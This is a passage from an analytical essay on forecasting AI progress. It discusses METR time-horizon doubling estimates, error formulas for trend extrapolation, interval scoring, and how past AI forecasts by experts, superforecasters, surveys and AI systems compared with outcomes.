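| Original | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 13-fold |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 21-fold |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | None given | 104-fold |
| Revised | Since 2019 | 197 days | None given | 13-fold |
| Revised | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 48-fold |
| Revised | Since 2024 | 89 days | None given | 300-fold |

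The choice of window matters more than the interval. On the revised suite, the interval for systems since 2023 implies growth of 23-fold to 113-fold over two years, a fivefold spread. Moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 raises the estimate from 13-fold to 300-fold.

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Revising the suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because measured horizons fell for older systems and rose for newer ones. The new figure is inside the old interval, but METR points out that the interval describes how the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs. Staying inside the interval after a partial revision is therefore less reassuring. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time moves by less than 10% covers only errors in the human times, not a different suite or window.

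In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues used the suite with much longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). Whether progress seems to have sped up or slowed down that year depends on the choice of window. It seems to accelerate steadily if we compare the estimates of 7 months, 4.3 months (131 days) and 3.6 months, but it seems to slow down if we start from the January estimate of 2.9 months for systems since 2024.

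Short windows follow recent changes better, but they are much noisier. Suppose horizons double every six months and systems scatter around the trend by half a doubling. With six systems spread evenly over one year, the standard error on the growth rate is 0.6 doublings a year, and the 95% range for the doubling time is about 4 to 14 months. With 21 systems spread over four years, the range is 5.5 to 6.6 months.

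Real estimates for single years vary roughly as expected. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Both single-year figures are longer than the 109 days METR later estimated on its original suite for the whole period since 2024. The later fit includes more systems, but with so few points, how the line is fitted probably matters too.

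Measured growth can also depend on where on the scale the window starts. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, near the bottom of the flat stretch that Fithian found, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may be an effect of the scale.

The best reason for choosing a window of data is one that doesn't depend on the result. Tadepalli uses the figures since 2023 because the model is about applying leading systems to research, and that is the period in which developers have done so. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time corresponds to a growth rate of 1.57 to 2.36 a year in natural logarithms. That range is reasonable for the average pace since 2023 but too narrow for the next two years, because it leaves out everything in the last two columns of the first table.

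### Exponential, accelerating or levelling off

In March 2025, METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and noted that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings for such a curve.

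A hypothetical example shows how little we can learn from early data. Suppose the leading horizon has just reached 12 hours after six doublings in 26.5 months. We can fit three curves that agree at the beginning and end of this period.

| Curve | Largest gap from the exponential so far | Horizon in one year | Horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | None | 79 hours | 520 hours |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time than the last | 0.23 doublings | 133 hours | 2,500 hours |
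| Levels off at 100 hours | 0.08 doublings | 49 hours | 87 hours |

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, so nobody could detect gaps of 0.08 or 0.23 doublings in such data. Yet after two years, the highest forecast is nearly 30 times the lowest. The choice of curve must therefore depend mostly on arguments about what causes progress.

People who expect acceleration mainly argue that AI will speed up AI research, a feedback loop that could make growth hyperbolic. Genewein and colleagues consider this possible, but note that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before it reaches infinity, which produces an S-shape. They don't know when those frictions would begin to matter for automated AI research. Cotra sees METR's finding about Anthropic as a sign that the feedback loop has started, but the doubled pace could also be a one-off change.

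*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, argues for a third possibility, that the recent speed-up is temporary. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and attributes much of this to scaling up reinforcement learning. That scaling can't continue for long once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the computing budget. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and a return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Even if growth slows as predicted, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend, or roughly two years ahead of it.

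The November figure of 3.6 months doesn't fit well with a slowdown in 2026, but a line fitted over several years responds slowly to recent changes. Commenters on the post pointed out that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. Noise might have inflated the recent 50% figures. The difference between the two horizons might equally come from METR fitting a separate slope for each system, which makes them diverge by chance.

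Data can rule out particular curves, but not whole families of them. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, while the accelerating curve published with *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of that year. β-redex, replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any system released that year would have eight times GPT-5's horizon. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes, so the objection was right. A curve that accelerates more gently, or later, would have been consistent with the same data.

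### A random walk with drift

Forecasters of other technologies have had to put intervals on short, noisy exponential trends too. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, as a random walk with drift and applied the same model to many technologies. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, so that an increase of 1 is a doubling. Then

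y next year = y this year + g + noise,

where g is the drift, or average yearly growth, and the noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of s.

If progress follows a straight line with scatter, an unusually good system doesn't change the forecast for later ones, which should fall back to the line. In a random walk, the gain is permanent and growth continues from the new level. AI progress probably has some of both, since real advances last because developers build on them, but some high scores are just lucky measurements.

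The error formula takes four steps:

1. The forecaster estimates g as the average of the last m yearly changes. Each change contains noise with variance s², so the average has an error with variance s²/m.
2. The forecast for T years ahead adds the estimated g T times. The error in g is therefore multiplied by T, and its variance by T², which makes it s²T²/m.
3. Before the forecast date, T more years of noise will arrive. The variances of independent errors add up, so these contribute s²T.
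4. Past noise and future noise are independent, so the total variance is

s²(T + T²/m).

Suppose s = 1 doubling a year, m = 4 years of data and T = 2 years. Uncertainty in growth alone has a variance of 2²/4 = 1, so the standard deviation is one doubling. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of 2^1.645, or about 3, on either side of the forecast. Yearly variation adds 2 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to √3, or about 1.73 doublings. The 90% range is then a factor of 2^(1.645 × 1.73), or about 7, each way.

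If the central forecast is 200 hours, the range is about 64 to 630 hours with growth uncertainty alone and 28 to 1,440 hours with yearly variation included. Putting an interval only on the doubling time gives the narrower range. Yearly variation adds more uncertainty than the growth rate when T is less than m, so for most AI forecasts of a year or two, the narrower range omits the larger source of uncertainty.

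Averaging yearly changes cancels all the intermediate values, so the estimate of g depends only on the first and last points, and errors in those two measurements can shift the whole forecast. On METR's original suite, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released about two years later, had one of 289 minutes. That is 5.1 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. On the revised suite, the same models had horizons of 3.6 and 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

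Measurement error also inflates s. If METR overestimates the horizon in one year, growth looks too fast that year and too slow the next. An error with a standard deviation of half a doubling adds 0.5 to the variance of the yearly changes. If the measured s is 1, the real standard deviation is about 0.7.

The example also assumes that the forecaster knows s. Four yearly changes give only a rough estimate of s, so the forecaster should replace the normal distribution with a Student distribution, which has fatter tails. This raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.35 and widens the range from a factor of 7 to a factor of 17.

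### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polyester fibre, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they picked a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from every possible date, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Since these overlap heavily, they also ran the procedure on simulated technologies to see how large the errors should be if the model were right.

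The errors grew with time as T + T²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because fast years tended to follow fast years, and slow years slow ones. Farmer and Lafond added a term that carries 63% of each year's shock into the next year's change. With this correction, errors from different technologies and forecast lengths matched a single Student distribution. In the example above, the correction widens the range from a factor of 7 to a factor of about 10, although the formula is only approximate with so little data.

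Forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. This suggests that most of these technologies had fairly stable growth rates, and it is an argument against using short windows of data. The model doesn't represent the breaks in cost trends, but the measured errors include their effect. Farmer and Lafond concluded that these breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

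The test somewhat favors the method, since a forecaster halfway through a series could not have known which technologies would still be improving at the end. Cost per unit is also steadier than a time horizon. Even Farmer and Lafond had trouble with units, because products such as televisions got better as well as cheaper. METR's revisions of its tasks cause a similar problem.

Rough estimates of s for AI range from about 0.5 to 2. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also varied more. DNA sequencing, the fastest, halved in cost 1.2 times a year with a standard deviation of 1.2 halvings. For transistors the figures were 0.7 and 0.35. Time horizons have grown faster than any of these, by 2.8 doublings a year since 2023, and extending the fitted relation that far gives an s of about 2. Greenblatt's figures for 2024 and 2025 correspond to 2.0 and 2.7 doublings, which would suggest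 an s of about 0.5, though two years are far too few to estimate it. The illustrative value of 1 lies between these estimates. The range in the example would be a factor of 2.7 if s were 0.5 and about 50 if s were 2.

Farmer and Lafond also used the method to estimate the chance that one technology overtakes another, and the same calculation works for AI developers. Suppose company B is one doubling behind company A but gains one more doubling a year than A does. In two years B should be one doubling ahead. If both forecasts have the variance of 3 from the example and their errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.4 doublings, and B has a 66% chance of being ahead. Companies share chips, published ideas and sometimes staff, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make B's lead more likely.

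### Allowing for a wrong model

The simplest way to include uncertainty about the curve is to assign weights to several models. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to the 3.6-month pace continuing, 30% to an immediate return to seven months, and 20% to an accelerating curve that starts at 3.6 months, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. After two years, these models predict 6.7, 3.4 and 10.4 doublings. To combine them, the forecaster repeatedly picks a model at random according to the weights and draws an outcome from it, then reads off the percentiles of all the outcomes.

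If every model has the spread of the worked example, the first model alone gives a 90% range of 14-fold to 730-fold growth. The mixture of all three gives 3-fold to 3,100-fold, with a median of 82-fold. Averaging the three central forecasts would have given nearly the same median but hidden the disagreement between the models.

The ends of the range depend heavily on the less favoured models. Almost all of the lowest 5% of outcomes come from the model that returns to a seven-month pace. If the forecaster lowers that model's weight to 10% and gives the difference to the 3.6-month model, the bottom of the range rises from 3-fold to 8-fold. The weights are judgements, so readers should be able to see and change them.

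Agreement between two models doesn't justify a narrower range if their errors are strongly correlated. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law with Wright's law, under which costs fall with cumulative production instead of time. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size. If the errors of two equally good models have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error by less than 3%. Two extrapolations of METR's data, or two models with parameters chosen by the same people, probably have strongly correlated errors too.

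A break in trend needs its own variance term, because the formula assumes that g never changes. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that g shifts, up or down, by an amount with a standard deviation of one doubling a year. In a two-year forecast, a shift at the start of the first year affects both years, so it contributes 0.2 × 2² to the variance. A shift at the start of the second year contributes 0.2 × 1², for a total of 1.

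We can add the uncertainty in the starting measurement in the same way. Opus 4.6's interval corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly one doubling, which also adds about 1 to the variance if we treat it as independent of the rest.

| Sources of error included | Variance after two years | 90% range each way |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 1 | Factor of 3 |
| And yearly variation | 3 | Factor of 7 |
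| And the starting measurement | 4 | Factor of 10 |
| And a possible break | 5 | Factor of 13 |

The break term grows roughly with the cube of time, so it soon becomes as large as the other terms. Over five years, growth and yearly variation alone give a range of a factor of 46, and the break term widens it to a factor of about 220.

The 20% is hard to justify with data, because one clear bend in the seven years since 2019 is consistent with a yearly rate anywhere from below 1% to about 80%. It is also hard to tell whether a bend was real. A short record can hide a bend, as Epoch AI warned about WeirdML, and a modeller who tries many dates and keeps the most striking one will find apparent bends in pure noise. If the evidence for a recent bend is ambiguous, putting weight on both the old and new growth rates is better than choosing between them.

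A forecaster can check all these choices against past errors by applying the same method from earlier dates, using only the data available then, and comparing the intervals with what happened. *The Customer Is the Builder* includes such a test, which fits the trend to systems released before coding agents took off and compares its predictions with later systems. If the past 90% intervals would have had to be 1.5 times as wide in doublings to contain nine of ten outcomes, the new interval should also be 1.5 times as wide, so a factor of 7 becomes about 19. The scatter of past points around the fitted line is a poor substitute for these errors, because the line was fitted to those points. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals based on such scatter were too narrow.

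AI has a short history and few independent trends, so a forecaster may have to use forecast errors from other technologies, such as the 53 that Farmer and Lafond pooled. These errors are better than none, but unlike AI, those technologies didn't help to design their successors.

### Stating an interval

A forecaster can put these pieces together as follows:

1. Name the quantity, the task suite, the success rate and the date, and state whether the forecast is about the true value or about what a tester will report.
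2. List the systems and dates behind the growth rate, and show the result for at least two other windows.
3. Calculate the error from growth and yearly variation with s²(T + T²/m), using a Student distribution if m is small.
4. Add the error in the starting measurement and, if the forecast is about a reported value, the error in the future measurement.
5. Give weights to other curves and to a break in trend, and publish the weights.
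6. Test the method from past dates and widen the interval if too many outcomes fall outside it.
7. State the probability the interval is meant to have and what it leaves out.

Starting from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, the three-model mixture, with its invented weights and spread, would forecast a 50% horizon of about 1,000 hours on METR-style software tasks in February 2028. The 90% interval would run from about 40 to 37,000 hours, assuming no deliberate slowdown and leaving out measurement error.

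## Checking forecast intervals against outcomes

Forecasters have been publishing dated predictions about AI for about ten years. Enough of those dates have passed to judge how good their intervals usually are, though nobody can grade a forecast for February 2028 yet.

### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are calibrated, about 80% of them will contain it. Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject could get 80% coverage by making eight out of ten intervals wide enough to be sure of containing the true value and the other two so narrow that they are almost certain to miss it.

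The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − a, it is

score = width + (2/a) × distance by which the outcome falls outside,

and lower is better. For an 80% interval, a is 0.2, so each point outside the interval costs 10. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 50 to 70 for a benchmark score, and the outcome is 85. The interval is 20 wide and misses by 15, so it scores 20 + 10 × 15 = 170. An interval of 40 to 90 would have contained the outcome and scored 50. If the outcome had been 60, the narrow interval would have scored 20 and the wide one still 50.

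The multiplier is chosen so that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Raising the top of an 80% interval by one point always adds 1 to the penalty for width, and it takes 10 off the penalty for a miss if the outcome is higher still. This lowers the expected total as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of a higher outcome. The same applies at the bottom, so the best interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the forecaster's actual beliefs. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as time horizons, width and misses are better measured in doublings, because in hours one miss at the high end could outweigh dozens of other forecasts.

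Counting misses is a simple test of calibration. Ten calibrated 80% intervals should miss twice on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of five or more misses is about 3%, so a forecaster with that record probably makes intervals that are too narrow.

Outcomes in AI are rarely independent, because one new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use in the same year. Suppose one year in four is a fast year, and half of all intervals miss in fast years but one in ten misses in other years. The average miss rate is still 20%, but the chance of five or more misses among ten questions about the same year rises to 16%.

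Surprises are also correlated over time, because a forecaster who assumes too low a growth rate will keep underestimating progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a researcher who found two coding models well above expectations but made only a modest adjustment, since some models are bound to be large jumps. The next models then beat expectations again.

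### Brundage's Atari forecasts

In early 2016 Miles Brundage plotted the best scores that a single algorithm had achieved across several dozen Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional game tester. Brundage extended the trend with a straight line and an exponential, and predicted that the median score across games would be 190% to 250% by the end of the year. One new DeepMind system scored near the bottom of that range and another near the top.

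Brundage forecast with 80% confidence that the median would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a best result of 434%, but the system that achieved it used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best result with comparable resources was 223%. Brundage had not specified whether the forecast assumed a fixed computing budget, so whether it came true depended on which result was chosen afterwards for the comparison.

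The review also graded looser predictions, such as a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved. It used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brundage got 0.22 and called this slightly better than chance. (The published calculation includes a conditional forecast that the post says it excludes. Without it, the score is 0.21 over 11 forecasts.)

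Brundage's calibration was better than that judgment suggests. The 11 probabilities add up to 7.75 expected successes, and seven of the forecasts came true. A perfectly calibrated forecaster using the same probabilities would score 0.19 on average. The score is mediocre mainly because eight of the probabilities were 60% or 70%, and cautious forecasts can't score very well.

All four misses overestimated progress, but several of the predictions had no upper limit, so they could not have missed by underestimating it. All three extrapolations of Atari trends succeeded, but two of them were ranges for the same number, so one outcome settled both.

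### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

Four years later, the errors were in the opposite direction. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was about 68%.

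Both results fell outside the forecasters' intervals. The other two outcomes fell inside, though progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool a classifier. If the four outcomes were independent and the intervals were calibrated at 90%, the chance of two or more misses would be about 5%.

Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

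The deadline mattered even more for MATH. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a benchmark improves in jumps, a good forecast may need two peaks, one for the jump arriving before the deadline and one for after, which a single interval around a smooth trend can't represent.

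Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The results for MATH (69.6%) and MMLU fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his respective forecast distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU missed badly again. Steinhardt had given his reasoning in advance, so he could check that too. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

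An older set of expert forecasts shows no bias toward dates that were too early or too late. Levermore (2023) graded a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Their answers implied that about nine should have been reached by early 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had. Some milestones were ambiguous, so his 90% interval for the number reached was 7 to 15.

### The tournament of 2022

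In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics answered 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
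|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Those figures exaggerate the failure, because fast progress in language models makes all four outcomes more likely, so they could reflect one large surprise rather than four separate ones. If the outcomes always occurred together, the chance of all four would be 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters.

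The experts' lead was specific to AI. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and one continuing the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend algorithm.

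These forecasters were not generally pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In early 2025, a statistical model and a large group of people forecast results on some of the same benchmarks about a year ahead, which makes their forecasts useful to compare.

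The model comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). It uses a straight line to predict leading systems' Elo ratings from their release dates, then an S-curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. An Elo rating measures how often people prefer a system's answers to those of its rivals. The human forecasters were 421 volunteers in a survey by AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports their answers and the outcomes.

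| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Model, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | — | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | — | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | — | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
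| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | — | 2% | 0.6% |

The model was slightly closer than the survey on the first two benchmarks and far worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models. Survey respondents could take OpenAI's o3 into account, and their median on RE-Bench was almost exactly right. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because METR had put little effort into getting the best performance from the agents whose scores the model used, and the outcome of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

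When Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on past data, its typical error was about 10 percentage points. Its three errors for January 2026 were about 6, 16 and 24 points, with a typical size of 17. The 24-point error is for RE-Bench, measured as a share of the highest score the team thought possible. Some of the past tests covered only two months, so they gave little idea of how well the method would do over a year.

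They also gave a 95% interval for when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, from August 2025 to May 2033, with a central estimate of December 2026. Agents matched the experts by the end of 2025, so the interval contained the outcome and its interval score is its full width, 93 months. An interval from August 2025 to December 2026 would have scored 16. Both count as hits in a coverage test, but the wide one was of little use for planning.

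Survey participants could add 80% intervals, and roughly a third to two-fifths of them did so on each question.

| Question | Share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

Altogether, 77.5% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome. This is close to 80% because people were too cautious on some questions and much too confident on revenue, and the averaging hid both errors. The total is also limited evidence of calibration because there were only seven outcomes, and intervals on the same question did not miss independently. If they had, coverage among a question's 111 to 149 intervals would rarely have been more than about 7 points away from 80%, but for revenue it was 22 points below.

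Part of the revenue miss came from the survey's outdated starting figure. It put the three companies' combined revenue rate at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the combined rate was already about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the later starting point. In ratio terms, the old figure explains about half of the miss, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

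On Cybench, many forecasters thought developers would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that their systems were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected the score to rise quickly to about 90%, as benchmark scores often do once they start to climb. Epoch AI found those arguments reasonable and couldn't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two members of the group did worst on RE-Bench because they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

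### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

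The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's old long-run estimate. METR's January estimate of 131 days per doubling would have given nearly 6 hours by the end of the year. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early November 2026. LEAP's panel was therefore less accurate than a simple trend line available on METR's website.

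AI progress in mathematics also outpaced many forecasts. By mid-August 2026, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Forecasters had generally expected the most famous problems to take a decade or more. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts on the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. The median expert's answer was 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Spread evenly over the period, that is about four percentage points a year.

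Metaculus forecasters gave similar dates on a stricter question. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, with a 25% chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people had answered. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the result, so a proof found with human help might not count. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance of yes on isinlor's (2020) *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*.

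Progress on open problems is harder to forecast than progress on a benchmark such as FrontierMath, where people could extrapolate from a recent score. The number of open problems solved had long been zero, and that count doesn't show whether a system is getting close to solving one.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 cover a wider range of work. In January, Cotra chose five pairs of tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and a 20% chance of completing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence graded them in mid-August. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. They could probably make a passable visual novel. The hardest mathematical target was research good enough for a top journal. Cotra thought AI systems had met it "in spirit", although they might not have been able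 to write up the paper by themselves.

That makes about three of the five easier tasks and perhaps one of the five harder ones, with more than four months left. If the forecasts were calibrated, we would expect four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, but the count alone is consistent with good calibration. Cotra's forecast of METR's 50% horizon did worse, and already looked too low by early March. Practical work was roughly on track. No AI system was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, the harder task in its pair, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party, the easier task.

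### Direction, method and expertise

Since 2021, forecasts of what AI systems can do have more often been too low than too high, and the low forecasts have missed by more. One forecaster misjudged the field's progress and was 38 points too low on MATH, while another made the smaller mistake of being 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

There are too many exceptions to justify adding a fixed correction to every forecast. Brundage's errors in 2017 were all overestimates. By August 2026, events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, according to Lifland and colleagues. Outside the laboratory, revenue grew much faster than people expected, but public concern about technology rose more slowly than expected. There is also a selection effect, because a benchmark on which scores barely change attracts less attention than one that AI systems master within a year.

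Many public predictions can't show whether forecasters are overconfident. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its yearly predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It grades whether each event happened, not the accuracy of a stated probability, so the 48% hit rate could reflect either overconfidence or a deliberate choice to make bold predictions.

Simple trends have a better record than unaided judgement wherever there was a trend to extend. They were more accurate in the 2022 tournament, in Brundage's review and on METR's time horizon in 2026. People did better on RE-Bench, where they knew about a new kind of model that the historical data barely covered. I would therefore start from the trend and depart from it only for a specific, recent reason. Even with a good reason, forecasters can overcorrect. On FrontierMath, the survey's median was about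 30% too low before o3 came out and about 10% too high afterwards.

Experts clearly beat generalists on AI in 2022, and Steinhardt also ranked AI experts above superforecasters for 2023. By 2026 the experts had lost this advantage. LEAP's superforecasters matched them on the year-end time horizon and were closer to the trend on the eight-hour question. One likely reason is that most generalists now follow language models closely, which few did in 2022.

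### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on general questions. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems and superforecasters questions about future events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

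Some of these questions come from prediction markets, and the forecaster sees the current market price. Dominus (2026) checked in *The copier line* whether any entrant improved on that price. As of 11 August, none of the 527 entrants reliably did after correction for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came close. On market questions, parity between humans and machines may largely mean that both have learned to stay near the price.

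Metaculus avoids part of this problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals still won its spring 2026 tournament, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. A wider review, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), ranks bots above the public, level with active forecasters and below the best ones.

Results on questions about petrol prices or global temperatures are weak evidence of skill at forecasting technical progress. The closest evidence is in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions and tested six models on them, counting mainly advances from after each model's training data ended. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. But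 it was right only 49% of the time when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

All six models also predicted dates that were too late, by averages of 5 to 36 months. This is probably partly because the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026. It left out those still to come, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic. The poor yes-or-no results are harder to attribute to the test's design, because those questions included altered claims that didn't come true. But many of the questions depend on fine details, such as whether one drug prolongs the effect of another, and human specialists might not do much better.

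These advances come from eight scientific disciplines, and newer systems have overtaken the models tested. We therefore don't know whether the best current systems can forecast AI progress better than a trend line. AI systems have some use as graders. Cotra had two models assess the January predictions, and they agreed with each other on most of them. One at first judged that AI could already make a coherent four-minute film from a short prompt, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

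### From one year to ten

The forecasts that matter most for policy reach much further ahead. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert expected this by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A good record on one-year questions only weakly supports forecasts this far ahead.

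Different errors dominate short and long forecasts. In a random walk with drift estimated from four years of data, error in the estimated growth rate contributes 20% of the variance of a one-year forecast and 71% for a ten-year forecast. Possible breaks in the trend make the difference larger. A one-year test therefore mostly measures how well a forecaster allows for ordinary year-to-year variation, while success over ten years depends on getting the growth rate right and anticipating how it will change.

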